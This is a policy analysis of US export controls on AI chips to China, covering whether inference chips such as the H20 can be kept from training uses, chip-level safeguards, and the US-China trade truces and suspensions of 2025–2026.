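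The last argument is that Washington can adjust chip sales as conditions change. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) suggest allowing sales of American chips that match the best China can mass-produce, and capping the number sold. They estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and would aim to keep that ratio at eight or nine. If American capacity stayed the same, a fall from ten to eight would let China expand its computing power by about a quarter. Representative John Moolenaar, a Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, prefers a stricter version that would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below ten.

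Both plans need a reliable count of China's chips, but Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge that estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000 AI chips. Their proposal covers AI chips in general. If officials applied it to inference chips and measured capacity by computing speed, they would underrate the H20 and the LPU, whose value lies mainly in their memory. A cap on inference chips should therefore measure memory bandwidth as well.

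Opponents think the distinction between training and inference leads to the wrong policy. Axios (2025) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, lobbied Congress against the H20 in July 2025, arguing that it was still among the best inference chips available. Rhodium Group says some observers similarly saw the success of DeepSeek's models as a reason to extend the controls to chips like the H20, so that China could deploy less AI.

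Somala, who used to work for the House committee that Moolenaar chairs, adds that inference chips stay useful for longer than training chips. He estimates that the computing speed of leading chips triples every two years, while their memory bandwidth grows only 1.6-fold. At those rates, a chip that matched the best when new would, four years later, have 11% of the leading computing speed but 39% of the leading bandwidth. A mistaken sale of inference chips would therefore do harm for longer, which weakens the claim that sales are easy to adjust.

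### Inference chips as a confidence-building measure

People have informally discussed using inference chips to build confidence between the two governments, but no one seems to have published a detailed plan. Comments on the H20's return to the Chinese market in July 2025 come fairly close. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that the decision added to goodwill from recent diplomacy, but Wu and an analyst it quoted both saw the controls as something to bargain with.

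Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Axios that blocking the H20 even though it complied with the published limits had sent the wrong message to American companies and world markets. The same reasoning could apply to governments. If the US blocks a chip that complies with its published limits, China has less reason to trust the next limits. On this view, keeping to a published limit on inference chips might reassure China more than a one-off sale would.

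The nearest formal proposal is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which includes "inference-only chips" among the possible building blocks of such agreements. Manufacturers would make chips that were efficient at inference but useless for training, or modify existing ones through firmware, stronger security and operating licences. A country could then point to its chips as evidence that it was not training new models. According to the paper, companies could probably repurpose many of today's specialised chips for training, so future ones would need a stricter design.

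That proposal would let the country that owns the chips reassure other countries, whereas a goodwill gesture is meant to reassure the country that receives them. Selling China truly inference-only chips might do some of both, but China also has many ordinary AI chips, and the new ones would reveal little about how it used the rest. Selling such limited chips would also be a weak sign of American goodwill.

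## Can chips sold for inference be kept from other uses?

The proposal to start by selling inference chips assumes that running a model does little to help build a better one. That was roughly true when developers trained models mostly on fixed collections of text, but it is much less true now that models learn partly from text they generate themselves.

### How inference feeds training

A new model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of existing text. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. For example, the model might write eight attempts at fixing a bug in a program, and software runs each one against a set of tests. If three pass, the training chips adjust the weights to make similar attempts more likely. The chips that generate the attempts then load the new weights, and the cycle starts again.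 *RollPacker* (2025) calls the three stages rollout, reward and training.

Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, because a chip does the same work whether a customer reads the answer or a program scores it. Each update changes the model, so it has to keep generating new attempts, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains. In pretraining, by contrast, developers can reuse the same text. Memory bandwidth is the main limit here too, according to *SortedRL* (2026), so the H20 suits this stage.

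Models also write training material directly. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American developer Reflection AI describes using agents to remove features from working programs and turn the gaps into exercises. Other models judged whether the exercises were fair. Reflection later trained Beam on examples written by two specialised versions of the same model.

### What share of the computing goes on generation?

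When the same chips do every stage, researchers can time each stage directly. In *History Rhymes* (2025), which allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens, generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. The share was lower in other measurements, at 71% for one task in *RollPacker* and an average of 64% over 20 cycles in *EfficientRollout* (2026). It can be lower still for agents, because they spend time waiting for other software. In *RollArt* (2025), a model learning to fix software spent 54% of each cycle generating, 23% training and 15% setting up test environments.

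Larger runs often use separate chips for generation and training so that both can run at once. The table shows how five runs divided their chips. Three of them, *FlashNext-RL* (2026), *T1* (2026) and *Maco-RL* (2026), trained agents for programming and similar computer work. The other two are Beam and a production run at Alibaba that Gao and colleagues describe.

| Run | Training | Generation | Generation's share |
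|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba production run | 1 part | 5 parts | 83% |
| Beam | 1,920 chips | 8,576 chips | 82% |
| *FlashNext-RL* | 1 machine | 3 machines | 75% |
| *T1* | about half the chips | about half the chips | about 50% |
| *Maco-RL* | 64 chips | 32 to 40 chips | 33–38% |

In *FlashNext-RL*, the training machine still had to wait for the other three. In *T1*, generation took about 16 minutes and training about 41. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, found that the two stages usually take similar amounts of time. Generation can therefore need from a third to more than four-fifths of the chips. Beam and the Alibaba run, which both used thousands of chips, are at the upper end.

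### How much of a run could inference chips carry?

Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in just under four weeks. The main reinforcement learning took another four weeks, with up to 1,920 chips training and 8,576 generating. Multiplying chips by weeks gives:

Pretraining: 6,144 × 4 ≈ 24,600 chip-weeks

Reinforcement learning, training: 1,920 × 4 ≈ 7,700 chip-weeks

Reinforcement learning, generation: 8,576 × 4 ≈ 34,300 chip-weeks

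Generation's share: 34,300 / 66,600 ≈ 52%

About half of the chip time went to inference. This estimate is rough because it uses the peak number of chips and omits an intermediate training stage and all of Reflection's experiments.

A Chinese developer could in principle do that half on H20s. The GB300 reads its memory about twice as fast as the H20 and does 8-bit arithmetic roughly 16 times as fast. Replacing the 8,576 generating chips would therefore take about 17,000 H20s if memory speed were the only limit, or about 137,000 if computing speed were. Beam would probably need a number well inside that range, because its agents processed a lot of input as well as generating output. Reflection reused earlier results for more than 94% of the input, but for much of the run its chips processed more new input than they generated output. China as a whole could obtain even the larger number of H20s.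 Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that the country legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s.

Researchers in China have already tried splitting the work this way, with H20s generating and H800s training. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared three clusters that cost about the same to rent: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. The mixed cluster was 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as the others. The H20 was 2.7 times as cost-effective as the H800 for generation, while the H800 was 3.1 times as cost-effective for training.

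Gao and colleagues found a smaller benefit for agents, which read more. Their best mix of chips was 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as spending the same money on H800s alone. It also worked over an ordinary Ethernet connection between two separate clusters, so the H20s did not have to be wired into the same machine as the training chips.

Comparisons at equal cost understate what H20s are worth to a company that cannot legally buy more fast chips. Suppose the company has 10,000 fast chips and divides them as Reflection did, with about 1,800 training the model and 8,200 generating attempts. If imported H20s took over the generation, all 10,000 fast chips could train. The run would go five times as fast only if the H20s generated attempts five times as fast as the 8,200 chips did, which would take an enormous number of H20s. But adding fewer H20s would still let the company move some fast chips to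 training.

### Models trained on H20s

H20s can also do the training itself. The best-known case is Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese technology company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent stated in its documentation that it had trained the model on H20s, as *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) pointed out.

They also examined the training code. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design and did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. It split the model's weights and working data across many chips, in machines of eight, and let the chips read each other's memory directly over a fast network. The H20's large memory helped with this. The code shows only that Tencent used recent Nvidia data-centre chips, so the evidence that they were H20s is the company's own statement. Gupta and colleagues also say the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, but at 16 bits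 it has about 15%, so Tencent probably needed far more chips than it would have with H100s.

A later, smaller case is X-Coder, a coding model trained entirely on synthetic data, which a team from Tsinghua University, Microsoft Research Asia and Wuhan University described in January 2026. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes technology news, the team trained it on 128 H20s for 220 hours and then used 32 H200s for a week of reinforcement learning. The H20 stage took about 28,000 chip-hours, less than 1% of the total for Beam's pretraining, even before allowing for the H20's lower speed.

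There may be other cases, because few developers say what hardware they used. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found this after checking the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026. The known cases show that training on H20s is possible, but not that it is a cheap way to build a leading model.

### Why inference capacity is valuable in itself

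China could gain a lot from inference chips even if none of them were used to train a model. Reasoning models do better when they can write more intermediate steps, and each step takes more computation. Reflection found that Beam solved more software problems the longer it reasoned, up to a setting at which it solved 41% of a difficult set. Someone with more chips can therefore get better answers from the same model.

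Chips also determine how many copies of a model can work at once. On the earlier estimate that 16 linked H20s can serve about 70 users of a DeepSeek-sized model, 100,000 H20s could serve about 440,000. If each "user" is an agent writing software or handling insurance claims, that is a large workforce. (Agents with long histories need more memory, so the real number would be lower.)

Chinese companies have been short of this capacity. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, reportedly runs its Kimi K3 model on H20s and recommends using at least 64 of them. Demand was so high that the company soon ran out of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Hashim (2025), in *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*, quotes an Economist report describing inference chips as the bottleneck for China's AI industry.

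A cyber unit could use the same chips to look for security flaws. An AI agent searches one program at a time, but a unit with enough chips could run thousands of copies on different programs and repeat the search after every software update. Armies could use spare capacity to sort intelligence or test plans in simulation. Hashim, who opposes the sales, writes that the Chinese military has tried to obtain H20s. He also quotes the statement in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan that advanced computing enables "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities".

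Running more copies of a model helps most when the work can be divided. Ten thousand agents can search ten thousand programs at once, but they can't finish one long task ten thousand times as fast if each step depends on the last. Extra capacity is also less useful to a country whose models are too weak for the work. Chinese models are good enough for much of this work, so selling China inference chips would transfer real economic and military capacity.

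### Do China's other chips make the risk smaller?

Supporters of sales can reply that Chinese companies already have other ways to train models. Alibaba and ByteDance were doing so in Southeast Asian data centres by late 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), and more companies went offshore after Washington restricted the H20 that April. Some have reportedly used banned chips inside China. Reuters' *DeepSeek Used Nvidia's Blackwell Chips to Train AI Models Says US Official* (2026) quotes a senior American official as saying that DeepSeek did, and Tom's Hardware reports the same of Moonshot.

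Domestic chips are another source of computing power for training. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes training on a cluster of up to 8,000 Huawei Ascend chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* asks whether that is technically plausible. In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips*).

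These other sources weaken the claim that H20s would open up training to companies that could not otherwise do it. But fast chips are still scarce in China. A researcher at a large technology company there said that buyers wait several months for domestic ones. A company with some fast chips, but not enough, gains from H20s because it can move its inference to them and free its fast chips for training. China's other chips therefore make imported inference chips more useful for training, at least until Chinese factories can meet demand.

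A stronger argument for sales is that pretraining still needs fast arithmetic. Yan and colleagues found that even five times as many H20s could not match H800s at training. Restricting a faster chip therefore still does more to slow the development of China's best models than restricting an H20. The H20 is safer to sell than the H800, but buyers can use it for more than serving models to customers.

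### Which safeguards could limit the use of exported chips?

Washington could attach conditions to the chips or build limits into them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms for monitoring and restricting AI chips. The table uses those ratings and treats volume caps as ordinary export controls. Ansari did not rate chips designed to be poor at training, so for those the table follows *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The last column gives a buyer's likely objection.

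| Safeguard | What it detects or prevents | Readiness | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips designed to be poor at training | Prevents updates to a model's weights | Needs research | A less useful chip |
| Limits on links between chips | Prevent training across many chips | Near-term in a data centre, speculative on the chip | Restricts how the buyer builds its clusters |
| Operating licences | Let the issuer stop a chip | Need research | A rival holds the off switch |
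| Location checks | Detect chips in the wrong place | Near-term | Reveal where the chips are |
| Volume caps | Limit total capacity | Usable now | Rationing |
| Inspections | Detect missing or rewired chips | Usable now | Foreign officials in data centres |

A chip that could not train at all could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning, or write training data, and send the text to other chips. Blocking training would therefore not restrict the half of Beam's computing that was used for generation. Software that identifies workloads has the same problem, because generation for reinforcement learning is itself inference. Ansari reports that such software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion.

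Limiting the links between chips is more promising. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large sets of numbers, while a chip that answers questions sends out only text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. It suggests this would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see the customer's code.

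A tight enough limit could also hinder reinforcement learning, because the generating chips must keep loading new weights. Beam's 8-bit version takes up about 503 gigabytes. US officials have asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second, at which a group of chips could load Beam in about eight minutes. That would not stop a run like *T1*, where each update took nearly an hour. At 10 megabytes per second, loading would take 14 hours:

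503,000 megabytes / 10 = 50,300 seconds ≈ 14 hours

That would be workable for a company that installs a new model every few months, but not for a developer who needs fresh weights every hour. Generated text would still fit within the limit, since 128 chips running at the H20's top speed for the 70-gigabyte model considered earlier would produce about 270,000 tokens, or roughly 1 megabyte, per second. A developer might get around the limit by sending only the changes to the weights, or by updating less often. Ansari also warns that training methods need less and less communication, and that startups have pretrained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. No published analysis sets a threshold that would block leading training runs without disrupting legitimate work.

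Operating licences would give Washington more control. The chip would need to receive a signed message at regular intervals, and would stop or slow down if the message did not arrive. One design would slow it to 1% of its normal speed. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take about four more years for enough chips to have them. A licence alone would not detect how the chip was being used, so the chip would also need a meter. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging and an owner could interfere with them.

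Chinese buyers would probably object most to this safeguard. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that a rival might hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict the chips in unexpected ways. They mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries design the security parts together, or that each supplies its own processor and the chip locks if the two disagree. A chip sale between the United States and China does not involve that much cooperation. China's government is already wary of American control over its chip supply, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*.

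Location checks are easier to build. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its position. More importantly, the check would not reveal whether a chip in the right Shanghai data centre was being used to train a model. Location checks, which the Chip Security Act would encourage, therefore address smuggling rather than how chips are used.

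Inspectors could count chips and check the cables connecting them, and security cameras could record changes between visits. Such access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. But inspections take a lot of staff, and American officials already have trouble getting access to licensed users in China. A Chinese company would also worry that the inspectors were learning about more than its chips.

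A volume cap doesn't require access to the chips, since Washington only has to count what it licenses. Washington would have to set the cap assuming that some of the chips will help train models and some may reach the military. A cap is less intrusive for a buyer than a chip that sends data to a foreign government. Smuggling would weaken the cap, so it would work better with location checks.

The licence could also include a written promise not to use the chips for training. Without a way to detect a breach, the promise would mainly deter companies that fear losing future supplies. A contract is easier to enforce under remote access, where the operator keeps the chips and can cut off a customer. The strictest arrangement would let Chinese customers send text to models that the operator had loaded, but not load their own weights. They could still use the answers as training data, but could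 not run reinforcement learning on their own models on the operator's chips. This would come closer to inference-only use than any exported chip can, but Chinese companies would depend on a foreign operator for every answer.

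## Did the reciprocal suspensions of 2025 and 2026 hold?

The suspensions that the United States and China agreed to in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 were still in force in early December 2026. By then both governments had renewed them, but only for about two months. The agreement covered specific measures, and both governments kept adding restrictions it did not cover. Whether a new restriction looks like an attack or retaliation depends on what came before it, so this section describes the events in order.

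### The Geneva truce of May 2025

By mid-April 2025 the United States had put new tariffs of 145% on Chinese goods, and China had put tariffs of 125% on American goods. On 4 April China also began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. That month it banned exports of dual-use items to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It also put 11 American firms on its unreliable entity list.

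Officials met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May. In a joint statement the next day, each side cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days, which left the American rate at 30% and the Chinese rate at 10%. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The statement put no limits on American export controls.

The first quarrel began a day later, on 13 May, when BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US export controls. It said Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology and without a licence. BIS soon dropped the worldwide wording but kept the warning. American officials could say they were only explaining existing law, but China's Commerce Ministry said the guidance undermined what the two sides had agreed in Geneva.

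American officials complained in turn that Chinese rare-earth licences were arriving far too slowly. The shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026). Washington thought China had promised in Geneva to allow rare-earth exports. But China's licensing rules applied to exports to every country, so Beijing could argue that they were not a countermeasure against the United States, and the joint statement did not settle whether they were.

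In late May and early June, Washington restricted sales to China of chip-design software, some jet engine technology and ethane, a gas that Chinese plants turn into plastics. On 30 May President Trump accused China of violating the Geneva agreement. The United States had made the first new move with the Huawei guidance, but it saw its later restrictions as a response to China's delay in issuing licences. That delay had no clear starting date, so it is hard to say who broke the truce first.

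### The London talks and the restored software sales

Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. China agreed to resume issuing rare-earth licences, and the United States agreed to withdraw the restrictions it had imposed over the delay.

The US carried out its side of the bargain about three weeks later. On 2 July the government sent letters to two large ethane exporters revoking their licence requirement, according to *China, US ease export curbs but Trump's Vietnam deal risks blowback* (Sun, 2025). China had been buying about half of American ethane exports. The next day the software companies Synopsys and Cadence said the government had notified them that the restrictions were over and that they were restoring their Chinese customers' access. Siemens had already restored access for its Chinese customers.

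Both sides kept their commitments, but the United States gave up only measures that were a few weeks old. China kept its April licensing rules and could slow the licences again. Analysts told Sun that the thaw was fragile, partly because a new American trade deal with Vietnam included a crackdown on Chinese goods shipped through other countries.

The calmer period lasted through the summer. In July Washington said it would license Nvidia's H20 chip again, and on 11 August the two governments extended the tariff truce until 10 November.

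### The affiliates rule and China's rare-earth expansion

On 12 September 2025 the United States added 23 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, two days before another round of talks, in Madrid. China replied on 13 September by opening two investigations, one into the price of certain American chips and the other into American chip policy. The Madrid talks went ahead anyway and produced an outline deal on the ownership of the video app TikTok.

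BIS issued the affiliates rule two weeks later. It took effect on 29 September and appeared the next day in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The rule immediately brought a large and uncertain number of Chinese companies under Entity List restrictions.

China announced its rare-earth expansion ten days later, on 9 October. It added five rare earths and processing equipment to the controlled list. It also claimed authority over some goods made abroad. A German magnet maker selling to a customer in Mexico could have needed Beijing's permission if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the magnet's value. The United States has long controlled foreign goods in a similar way, through its rules on American content and technology. Most of the Chinese measures were due to take effect on 8 November or 1 December.

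Trump answered on 10 October by threatening an extra 100% tariff and export controls on critical software, both from 1 November. On 14 October each country began charging the other's ships special port fees.

China's Commerce Ministry justified its measures by citing the restrictions the United States had introduced since the Madrid talks, including the affiliates rule. This plausibly explains the timing of the measures, but it explains their content less convincingly, because officials could hardly have drafted such a detailed system in ten days. Beijing had probably prepared the rules earlier and waited for an occasion to use them. Even so, the United States had provided that occasion by introducing, during a truce, a rule that affected far more companies than the Huawei guidance had.

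### The Busan meeting and the one-year suspensions

Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October. Ganglani summarises the truce as the US lowering tariffs in exchange for China acting against fentanyl ingredients, making new soybean purchases and pausing rare-earth controls. The two governments also agreed to hold regular talks on trade and investment.

The United States halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, suspended its port fees and dropped the threat of a 100% tariff. It also suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November. China suspended the October measures, its own port fees and several sanctions on American companies.

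The reciprocal suspensions were uneven. The United States loosened existing controls by suspending the affiliates rule, which had been in force for six weeks. Most of the October measures that China suspended had not yet taken effect, so American buyers only avoided a new obstacle.

The measures China actually loosened were older. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as industrial diamonds. It also suspended this ban, until 27 November 2026, so an American company could apply for a licence with some hope of getting one. People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) describes the suspended clause, which also called for stricter checks on the users of Chinese graphite.

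The two governments described one part of the bargain differently. The White House announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths and other minerals, and called this the de facto removal of controls dating back to 2023. China did not repeal those controls, and its April 2025 licensing rules stayed in force.

### The summits and the sanctions of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The main trade result was the Board of Trade, a new standing body in which US and Chinese officials would manage commercial disputes, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By then Washington had moved exports of the H200 chip to case-by-case review.

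Meanwhile, American agencies outside the trade talks added restrictions. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications equipment, took measures against Chinese products. The Department of Homeland Security acted under a law that bars imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang, a region in western China.

China replied on 5 August with several measures. It tightened export controls on drones and drone parts bound for the United States and barred American certification bodies from some factory inspections in China. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that China also opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers. It added seven American organisations to a sanctions list, six of them over Xinjiang. The seventh was an Arizona testing company that had helped with the telecommunications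 measures.

*Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026) notes that China had never before sanctioned firms for helping to enforce the US forced-labour law. An American company in China could now face penalties there for complying with US law. The Commerce Ministry called its response "generally restrained" and threatened further measures if Washington introduced new restrictions. The description was partly justified, because the ministry had left every suspension agreed in Busan in place and had taken no action on rare earths.

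The dispute did not prevent the next summit. Negotiators held their eighth round of talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before Xi's state visit. On the last day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce, due to expire on 10 November, would run until 10 January 2027. He said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*.

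The summit also produced a deal on Chinese imports of American coal in 2027 and 2028, a working group on agriculture and a plan to discuss tariff cuts. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) puts the value of the goods covered by the tariff cuts at $30 billion, while a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne in November puts it at $60 billion. The two figures would match if each country cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods. The two governments had not finalised the plan by early November.

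Both countries announced new restrictions in October. In the middle of the month, China published its draft controls on 23 AI technologies. The United States then ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies. On 20 October, China's Commerce Ministry objected and accused Washington of defining national security too broadly, according to People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

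### Did both sides renew their suspensions?

Washington extended its suspension of the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), on 5 November and published it on 9 November, the day the first suspension was set to end. BIS wrote that it would consider public comments on the rule in future rulemaking. If BIS does nothing more, the rule will come back into force when the suspension ends.

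China announced most of its renewals on 9 November as well. The table lists the main ones, based on the People's Daily report and AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

| Suspended measure | Suspended by | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 controls on rare earths and related goods | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Additional tariff of 24% on American goods | China | 10 January 2027 |
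| Sanctions on 11 firms on the unreliable entity list | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Export ban on 16 American organisations | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Port fees on American-linked ships | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | China | 27 January 2027 |

Some of these suspensions replaced a ban with a licensing system, so officials can still refuse to allow the trade. Chinese exporters still have to apply before sending dual-use goods to any of the 16 organisations. Dealings with the 11 listed firms also require an application, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

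The renewals also lasted only two months, whereas the original suspensions lasted a year. Two months may be enough for a negotiator who wants to keep up the pressure for a larger deal, but it is of little use to a carmaker deciding whether to sign a five-year contract for Chinese magnets, or to a Chinese company wondering whether its American supplier will still be able to ship in February.

American courts had meanwhile changed the tariff part of the bargain by striking down the tariffs that Trump imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The administration said it would replace them using Section 301, a trade law aimed at unfair foreign practices. China kept its own 10% tariff and warned that it would adjust its countermeasures if the United States imposed new ones.

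### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A week after the renewals, and three days before Trump was due to meet Xi again, the United States announced its largest new chip control in some time. The rule limits Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. BIS had decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that selling remote access to computing power was not an export. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data centre could therefore rent chips to customers in countries where it could not have shipped them.

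The reported dates for the rule vary slightly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents.) BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, the day the news agencies reported it. The rule was published and took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime.

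It has two main parts. The first requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted to China. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need this licence for their own data centres in the five countries, as long as the required reports are filed.

The second part applies worldwide. Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre serving Chinese companies on a large scale. The rule also covers data centres serving customers from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, and those that bought chips for another purpose but later start renting them to any of these customers. An American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without the country licence, but it still needs permission if it plans to rent many of them to a Chinese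 developer.

"Large scale" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million, in one data centre or in several that operate as a unit. Using the scores calculated earlier for two Nvidia chips, the threshold comes to:

H100: 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

B200: 12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 330 chips

That would be plenty for a university laboratory but far too little to train a leading model. Reflection AI pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 newer chips.

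The rule probably restricts training more than inference. A developer cannot easily divide a large training run among unconnected data centres, but a company that only needs inference could rent 300 B200s in each of ten separate places and stay below the threshold in all of them. The threshold also understates the capability of inference chips because it is measured in TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security intended the rule to cover both uses, since its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to computing power for "training or running" advanced models.

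Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Counting from 19 November, the deadline is 17 February 2027, more than five weeks after the truce is due to expire. BIS will judge their applications case by case, so Washington could approve much of the business or refuse nearly all of it, depending on whether relations improve.

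The licence requirement for data centres does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. BIS reasoned that these do not pose the same security threat. The exemption could matter a lot to companies such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops AI models. A data centre would have to know whether such a customer was using its chips to run recommender systems or to develop AI models, and the earlier evidence on workload monitoring suggests that this is hard to check without the customer's cooperation.

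The same document formally repealed a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, so the repeal gave China nothing new. Morrison Foerster also point out that BIS made contestable claims about whether some earlier data centre deals were already illegal. Data centre operators may therefore face legal risk over contracts they signed before November.

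### The split between Treasury and Commerce

BIS is part of the Commerce Department, but it said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the White House's National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

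The statement came during a public argument. Bessent had said on 13 November that four agencies wanted to put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on a trade blacklist, but that the Commerce Department had not agreed. Megaspeed rents out Nvidia chips and was under scrutiny over whether some had reached China illegally. It says it complies with all export control laws. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was facing criticism for being too lenient. Trump said that one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable.

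The Treasury may not have started the work. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cites two people familiar with the process who said the Commerce Department was completing such a rule and that the rule might help it answer its critics. Both accounts could be true if Commerce had a draft and the Treasury rewrote it.

The Treasury's role is surprising because Bessent had led the trade talks with China and announced the extension of the truce. Chinese officials could not assume that the department they negotiated with would restrain the rest of the government. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China much more than blacklisting one company, and that opinion in Washington was moving towards tighter controls.

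### The Shenzhen meeting and China's response

China objected at once. On 17 November its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted but also asked for consultations, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

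The rule probably did not break the truce. The terms the two governments published after Busan dealt with named measures, and none ruled out new controls on chips. China's complaint makes more sense as a claim about the spirit of the agreement, but that claim would apply equally to China's own August measures and its October draft AI controls.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that the two countries would never have a problem as long as both men were in charge.

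The results on trade were modest. Trump praised the Board of Trade for bringing more balance to the relationship, although it had held its first meeting, by video, only six days earlier. He also said he would ask Xi to buy more from American farmers. China's Commerce Ministry said a working group on agriculture would meet soon. The leaders left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, and the truce still ended on 10 January. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides might prefer to start with something easy, such as farm goods, which could help build trust.

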